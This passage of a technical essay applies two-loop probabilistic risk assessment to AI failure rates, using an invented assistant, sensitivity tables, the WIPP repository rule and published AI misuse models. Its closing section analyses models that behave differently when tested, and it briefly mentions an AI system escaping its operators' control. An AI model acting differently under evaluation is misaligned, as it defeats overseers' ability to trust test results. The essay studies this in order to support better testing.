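The test alone supports a much weaker claim than the updated curve does. With no failures in 100,000 uses, the 95% upper limit on φ is about 30 per million, and an analyst can't tell from the result where φ lies below that limit. A model that fails once per million uses passes the test 90% of the time, and one that fails five times per million passes 61% of the time.

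Suppose that three analysts agree on σ = 1 but disagree about the median, and all see the same clean test.

| Prior median | Mean before the test | Chance of a clean test | Mean after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 1.6 | 86% | 1.3 |
| 10 per million | 16.5 | 38% | 6.8 |
| 100 per million | 165 | 2.3% | 18.6 |

Their means differed by a factor of 100 before the test and still differ by a factor of 14 afterwards. The optimist's estimate hardly changed, because she expected a clean test. The pessimist's estimate fell a lot, and the result should also make him doubt his prior, which gave a clean test only a 2.3% chance.

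A claim of 6.8 failures per million after 100,000 clean tests is therefore only as good as the evidence from other training runs.

### Changing the spread and the grader

The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. The first pair of results applies before the clean test and the second pair after it.

| Assumption | Expected failures a month, before | Chance of more than 40, before | Expected failures a month, after | Chance of more than 40, after |
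|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 16.5 | 8.4% | 6.8 | 0.16% |
| σ = 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.4% | 8.9 | 0.02% |
| σ = 2 | 73.9 | 24% | 4.1 | 0.16% |
| Grader misses half of failures in the new test only | 16.5 | 8.4% | 8.9 | 1.0% |
| Grader misses half of failures in all tests | 33.0 | 24% | 13.6 | 3.4% |

Before the test, the spread σ has the largest effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the expected number of failures by more than six and the chance of a month with more than 40 failures by about sixty. This is partly because the analyst kept the median fixed, and a wider lognormal with the same median has a higher mean. If the mean is fixed at 16.5 instead, the chance of more than 40 failures is about 2.5% for σ = 0.5, 8.4% for σ = 1 and 7.4% for σ = 2. The chance is no longer highest for σ = 2 because the median has to fall to 2.2 per million, and most of the mean comes from a few runs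 with very high failure rates. An analyst who reports the effect of σ should therefore say whether the median or the mean was fixed.

After the test, the order of the expected numbers reverses, and σ = 2 gives the lowest. A wide prior includes many excellent and many terrible models, and the clean test rules out most of the terrible ones. The 95th percentile of φ is then between 14 and 17 per million for all three spreads. The test result can't be used to tell which spread is right, because the chance of passing was similar under all three (37%, 38% and 41%).

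If the analyst can't choose between the spreads, the outer loop can draw σ too. With equal probabilities for 0.5, 1 and 2, the chance of more than 40 failures before the test is about 11%. An analyst unwilling to put probabilities on σ could report a range of 0.4% to 24%. Li and colleagues describe this approach, called a probability box, for cases where data are scarce. They point out that it doesn't show which values inside the range are more plausible and has no built-in way to use new data.

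A grader that misses half of all failures affects two parts of the calculation. In the new test, 100,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 50,000 from a perfect grader, because some failures could have gone unnoticed. If the same grader also scored the earlier training runs, the analyst has underestimated their failure rates by half and must double every rate in the prior. The final estimate then doubles from 6.8 to 13.6 failures a month, and the chance of more than 40 rises about twentyfold.

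The 50% miss rate is invented. Real miss rates are hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as a failure. Two people labelled answers by hand for Chang and colleagues, and before they discussed their disagreements, their Cohen's kappa on what counted as a refusal was only 0.65.

### A new training run each month

The last change is to consider a whole year, in which the developer either keeps one model in service throughout or trains a new one each month by the same method. The training runs are independent, and the analyst treats the run-to-run distribution as known.

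| | One run all year | New run each month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the year | 198 | 198 |
| 95th percentile of the year's failures | about 620 | about 340 |
| Chance of at least one month above 40 | 13% | 65% |
| Expected failures after a clean test of the first model | 81 | 188 |
| Chance of at least one month above 40 after that test | 0.5% | 62% |

Without any test, retraining makes a disastrous year less likely but makes at least one bad month much more likely, for the same reasons as in the regulator's year of twelve releases.

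Once the first model has passed its test, retraining has the largest effect of any change tried here. The test lowers the expected number of failures by 116 with one run all year, but by only 10 with monthly retraining, because the tested model is replaced after the first month. Monthly retraining also raises the chance of at least one month above 40 failures from 0.5% to 62%. If the run-to-run distribution were uncertain, the analyst would also learn a little about the later models from the test.

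The developer could test every new model on 100,000 uses and release only those that pass without a failure. The expected number of failures in the year would return to 81, and the chance of any month having more than 40 would be about 2%. But only 38% of training runs would produce a model that passes, so twelve releases would take about 31 runs on average.

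## Reading, reporting and disputing the result

A two-loop simulation gives several numbers that look alike but measure different things. The table shows four of them for the invented assistant, which has a million uses a month, before and after its clean test of 100,000 uses.

| Output | Question it answers | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of φ | How likely is the next use to fail? | 16.5 per million | 6.8 per million |
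| 95th percentile of φ | What long-run failure rate is the analyst 95% sure the model stays below? | 52 per million | 17 per million |
| Probability that φ exceeds 40 per million | How likely is this model to break a limit on its long-run rate? | 8.3% | 0.12% |
| Predictive distribution of counts | How likely are more than 40 failures next month? | 8.4% | 0.16% |

The last two rows are close because a million uses are enough to bring a month's failure rate near φ. For a customer with only 10,000 uses a month, φ is the same, so before the test it still has an 8.3% chance of exceeding 40 per million. But a single failure in 10,000 uses is a rate of 100 per million, and the chance of at least one failure in a month is about 14%. A contract that sets a limit of 40 per million should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the long-run rate or to each month's record.

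If the 95th percentile of φ is 52 per million, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the developer has a model with a failure rate at least that high. People often misread this as a forecast that one month in twenty will have 52 failures or more. If φ is 10 per million, about 95% of months will have 15 failures or fewer, and a month with 52 will practically never happen. If φ is 52 per million, about half of all months will have at least 52 failures, and a bad month will have 64 or more. An operator who sees 52 failures in the first month therefore shouldn't attribute them to bad luck. Under the original prior, the best forecast for the second month is about 50.

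### A rule written for families of curves

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is an underground repository for US defence waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. It could open only after a two-loop calculation had satisfied the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), an edition of a rule first issued in 1985, sets the limits. Over 10,000 years, the total release of radioactive material must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a set amount, and less than one in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that amount. EPA asks for a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply, because nobody can prove what will happen over that time.

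These limits apply to two points on a risk curve of the kind that Kaplan and Garrick described. A companion rule, EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006), covers the uncertainty about which curve is correct. The applicant has to:

- give every uncertain parameter a probability distribution and sample from its entire range;
- generate enough curves that, at both points, the highest has at least a 95% chance of lying above the 99th percentile of all possible curves;
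- display the full range of curves;
- show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets the limits.

The second requirement determines the size of the outer loop. The highest of n independent curves lies above the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. Helton, Martell and Tierney, in *Characterization of Subjective Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, give the minimum as 298, but they used 300, so the error had no effect. They sampled 57 uncertain quantities in the outer loop, using three separate Latin hypercube samples of 100.

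The inner loop drew 10,000 possible futures for each of the 300 outer draws, as Helton, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment*. Each future specified when and where people would drill into the site, whether they would strike pressurised brine, how they would plug the hole, what kind of waste they would hit, and when potash mining would begin. These three million futures produced 300 curves.

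To test the mean, the analysts averaged each sample of 100 curves separately, which gave three estimates of the mean curve. At any release size, the 95% interval is

average of the three ± 4.303 × (their standard deviation)/√3

where 4.303 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for three estimates. The interval was narrow, and even the 90th-percentile curve lay well below the limits. EPA certified the repository in May 1998.

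The 95% in this test is the level of confidence that the simulation has calculated the mean curve accurately, so more computing narrows the interval even if nobody learns anything new about the repository. If 5% of the curves gave a 90% chance of exceeding the first limit and the others gave a 1% chance, the mean would be about 5.5% and the repository would pass. EPA's requirement to display every curve at least lets readers see such a split.

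Testing the mean is reasonable for WIPP because there is one repository with one future, and the pooled probability describes it. An AI model has millions of uses, so a regulator who copied the rule should also test the failure frequency φ itself. Before its clean test, the invented assistant would meet a limit of 20 per million on the mean, even though there is a 24% chance that its φ is above 20 per million.

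The WIPP curves also leave out uncertainty about how often people will drill. EPA required the analysts to assume that the region's drilling rate over the past 100 years would continue for 10,000 years, and none of the 57 quantities changed that rate. A regulator could likewise prescribe a pattern of use for AI systems. That would make different developers' results comparable, but the results would leave out uncertainty about how people will use the system, and a developer should report this beside the curves.

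Helton and colleagues call the drilling assumption conservative, meaning deliberately pessimistic. They advise against such assumptions, partly because it can be hard to tell which assumption is pessimistic. At WIPP, a more permeable borehole would let more waste seep into the rock layers above over thousands of years, but it would reduce the sudden releases to the surface during drilling. A similar problem arises with the invented assistant, where a σ of 2 looked more cautious than a σ of 1 but led to fewer expected failures after the clean test.

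The method is still in use. EPA describes a probabilistic assessment as a key requirement each time it recertifies the repository. EPA approved two replacement waste panels in August 2025 (EPA, 2025). The Department of Energy had first analysed a repository with 19 panels, including seven it expected to need later. EPA asked for a separate analysis of only the other 12.

### What AI risk models report now

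The AI risk models closest to this approach deal with misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs (level 1) | Phishing and fake business emails |
| Level 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; phishing for access to company networks |
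| Level 3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| Leading states (level 5) | Espionage |

In each scenario, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts gave estimates on a larger scale.

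The program fits distributions to each expert's best estimates and confidence intervals, simulates the total for each expert, and then pools the results. The output is a distribution over expected annual damage. The outer loop samples the experts' uncertainty, and multiplication replaces the inner loop. An insurer could therefore misread this distribution in the same way as the 95th percentile of φ. In an invented example, an attack on infrastructure succeeds once in 20 years on average and causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but about 95% of years have no damage and no year has $50 million. To estimate the damage in a bad year, the insurer would have to add an inner loop that draws the number of successful attacks and the damage from each.

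The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts' estimates of the increase varied more as the benchmark task got harder, so uncertainty grew with the assumed capability of the AI. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high capability, so an analyst who relied on them alone would draw curves that are too narrow where the human experts are least sure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

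Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a broader and less precise method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They point out that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. Assessors therefore place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the bands into a report card.

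Wide bands suit cases with little data, but they can hide progress. If the bands run from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 per million, the assistant's clean test lowers its mean from 16.5 to 6.8 and so moves it down a band. A test that lowered the mean from 9 to 2 would be more informative, but the band on the report card would stay the same.

No published AI risk model seems to draw the training run in its outer loop, though one may exist. Murray and colleagues' method takes a system's benchmark performance as given. Two training runs with the same score could still differ in how much they help with a particular attack, much as the 1B models trained with one recipe failed on different prompts. Since every attacker who uses a released model has the same weights, this difference would not average out across attackers. The analyst could include it by drawing one multiplier for the success probability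 in each outer-loop pass and applying it to all attackers. Measuring the multiplier's spread would require testing several training runs on the same attack tasks.

### Whether a decision needs more than the mean

In one important case, a decision needs only the mean of φ. If every failure costs the same and the operator wants the lowest expected cost, that cost is the number of uses times the mean of φ times the cost per failure. The shape of the curve makes no difference, even if all the uses share one model.

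Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give a more general condition. An analyst can average the outcome over the aleatory uncertainty before calculating its utility if the decision-maker's utility is linear in the outcome. If the hundredth failure in a month does more harm than the first, the analyst has to calculate the harm for each simulated month before averaging.

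Sharing one model makes such nonlinear losses matter much more, because it makes very bad months more likely. Suppose the operator has enough staff for 40 failures a month and pays extra for each one beyond that. Before the clean test, the expected excess is about 2.5 failures a month. If the model were known to fail exactly 16.5 times per million, which is the same mean rate, the expected excess would be practically zero.

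The mean also can't show whether more testing is worthwhile. For that, Straub and colleagues use the information value, which is how much better the decision-maker expects to do by learning an uncertain quantity before deciding. Their example is the choice between three sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository. A geological factor may have a large effect on the chance that erosion exposes the waste, but if learning it would not change which site is best, its information value is zero.

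Suppose releasing the assistant earns $20,000 a month and each failure costs $1,000 (invented figures). The developer can release or withhold it.

| What the developer knows before deciding | Expected profit per month | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original distribution of φ | $3,510 | – |
| The result of a test on 100,000 uses | $7,800 | $4,290 |
| φ exactly | $8,860 | $5,350 |

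Without further information, the developer releases the model because the expected profit is positive. With the test, the developer releases the model after two or fewer failures and withholds it after three or more. The test is therefore worth up to $4,290 for each month the model would be in service. An analyst who treated φ as exactly 16.5 per million would put the value of any test at zero.

### Whether the frequency exists

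Some risk scientists object to putting a distribution over φ at all. A frequency makes sense only if someone can say what would be repeated, even if nobody ever runs the experiment. The repeated cases are easy to imagine for ordinary requests to a chatbot, but much harder to imagine for a state's decision to attack a rival or for the first time an AI system tries to escape its operators' control.

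The objection seems right for such events. An analyst can still state a probability that one will happen, but a distribution over its frequency would not describe anything definite. Analysts should use the two-loop model only for events that come from a large group of similar cases.

A related complaint is false precision, since a 95th percentile of 52 per million looks equally authoritative whether it comes from three training runs or three hundred. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend that assessors describe the knowledge behind a probability and rate it as strong, moderate or weak. That would help here and take almost no effort. But their review of fairness tests for hiring systems found the more basic problem that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

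An analyst who can't justify a single probability can give an interval, such as 25% to 50%. A probability box, which Li and colleagues discuss, extends this to a whole distribution. The outer loop then searches for the parameter values that give the lowest and highest answers instead of drawing values at random. Suppose an analyst will say only that φ has a lognormal distribution with a median between 5 and 20 per million and a σ between 0.5 and 2. The probability that φ exceeds 40 per million is then between 1 in 60,000 and 36%. If the inner loop's answers are noisy, the search will tend to pick results that are extreme by chance, so the inner loop has to be long or replaced by a formula.

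Another method reverses the loops. The program draws a percentile at random and finds the lowest and highest φ that the box allows at that percentile. At the 80th percentile, for example, φ is between about 8 and 108 per million. The lower bound on the probability that φ exceeds 40 per million is the share of draws in which the whole interval lies above 40, and the upper bound is the share in which any part of the interval lies above 40.

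If both bounds are on the same side of the decision threshold, the analysts don't need to argue about the details. If they fall on opposite sides, as in this example, the box doesn't settle the decision. The ends of the intervals are also judgements, and choosing 20 rather than 25 as the highest median is no easier to defend than choosing a probability. Straub and colleagues see no reason to exclude probabilities for epistemic uncertainty, and justify them as degrees of belief or as a pragmatic choice.

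An analyst can combine the two approaches by using probabilities where there are data and an interval for a quantity such as the correction factor used to extrapolate σ from small models to large ones. Test results can also narrow the result if the analyst updates each candidate distribution separately, as in the assistant example, where the three spreads were each updated on the clean test.

### Failures that the model leaves out

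The hardest objection to answer is that the model may omit the failures that matter most. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that an AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. They compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Testing with real inputs gives some protection, because it counts every failure the grader recognises, even if nobody predicted it. A fault tree covers only the failures somebody put in it. But tests still miss harm that appears weeks later, types of failure the grader wasn't told to look for, and failures on kinds of input missing from the test set.

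Widening the outer distribution to cover these gaps works if the analyst is unsure how often a testable failure happens, for example because there are only a few training runs. It doesn't work for failures that the tests can't detect, because the program will count a clean test as evidence against them too. This is why the clean test removed so much of the extra risk under a σ of 2. A wider distribution for φ also doesn't allow for failures that are more harmful than expected.

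A separate term for undetectable failures is better. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, but the analyst doesn't update it with tests that could not have revealed those failures. If that term adds an expected 5 failures per million uses (another invented figure), the assistant's expected total is 21.5 a month before the clean test and 11.8 after it. The test lowers the total but raises undetectable failures' share of it from 23% to 42%.

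Models that behave differently when tested cause a worse problem, because then even a perfect grader and a realistic mix of inputs can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant can tell tests from real use and never fails a test, while its failure frequency in real use still follows the original distribution. Any other model passes the test of 100,000 uses 38% of the time. After a clean result, the probability that the assistant is behaving differently under test is

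0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.23

A clean test therefore makes this suspicion more likely. The expected number of failures is 9.0 a month instead of 6.8, and the chance of more than 40 is 2.0% instead of 0.16%.

More testing of the same kind can raise the expected number of failures, even if the test finds none. If the developer extends the test to a million uses and still sees no failures, the probability that the assistant behaves differently under test rises to 83%, because an ordinary model would pass a test that long only 2.3% of the time. The expected number of failures goes back up to 14 a month. Widening the run-to-run distribution can't reproduce this effect, because a longer test without failures lowers the estimate under any such distribution.

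The analyst can include the possibility as another unknown in the outer loop. But the 10% is a judgement, and clean tests of this kind can't show that it was too high. The developer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, perhaps built from past conversations. Failure counts from the first weeks after release are even better evidence, if somebody notices the failures.
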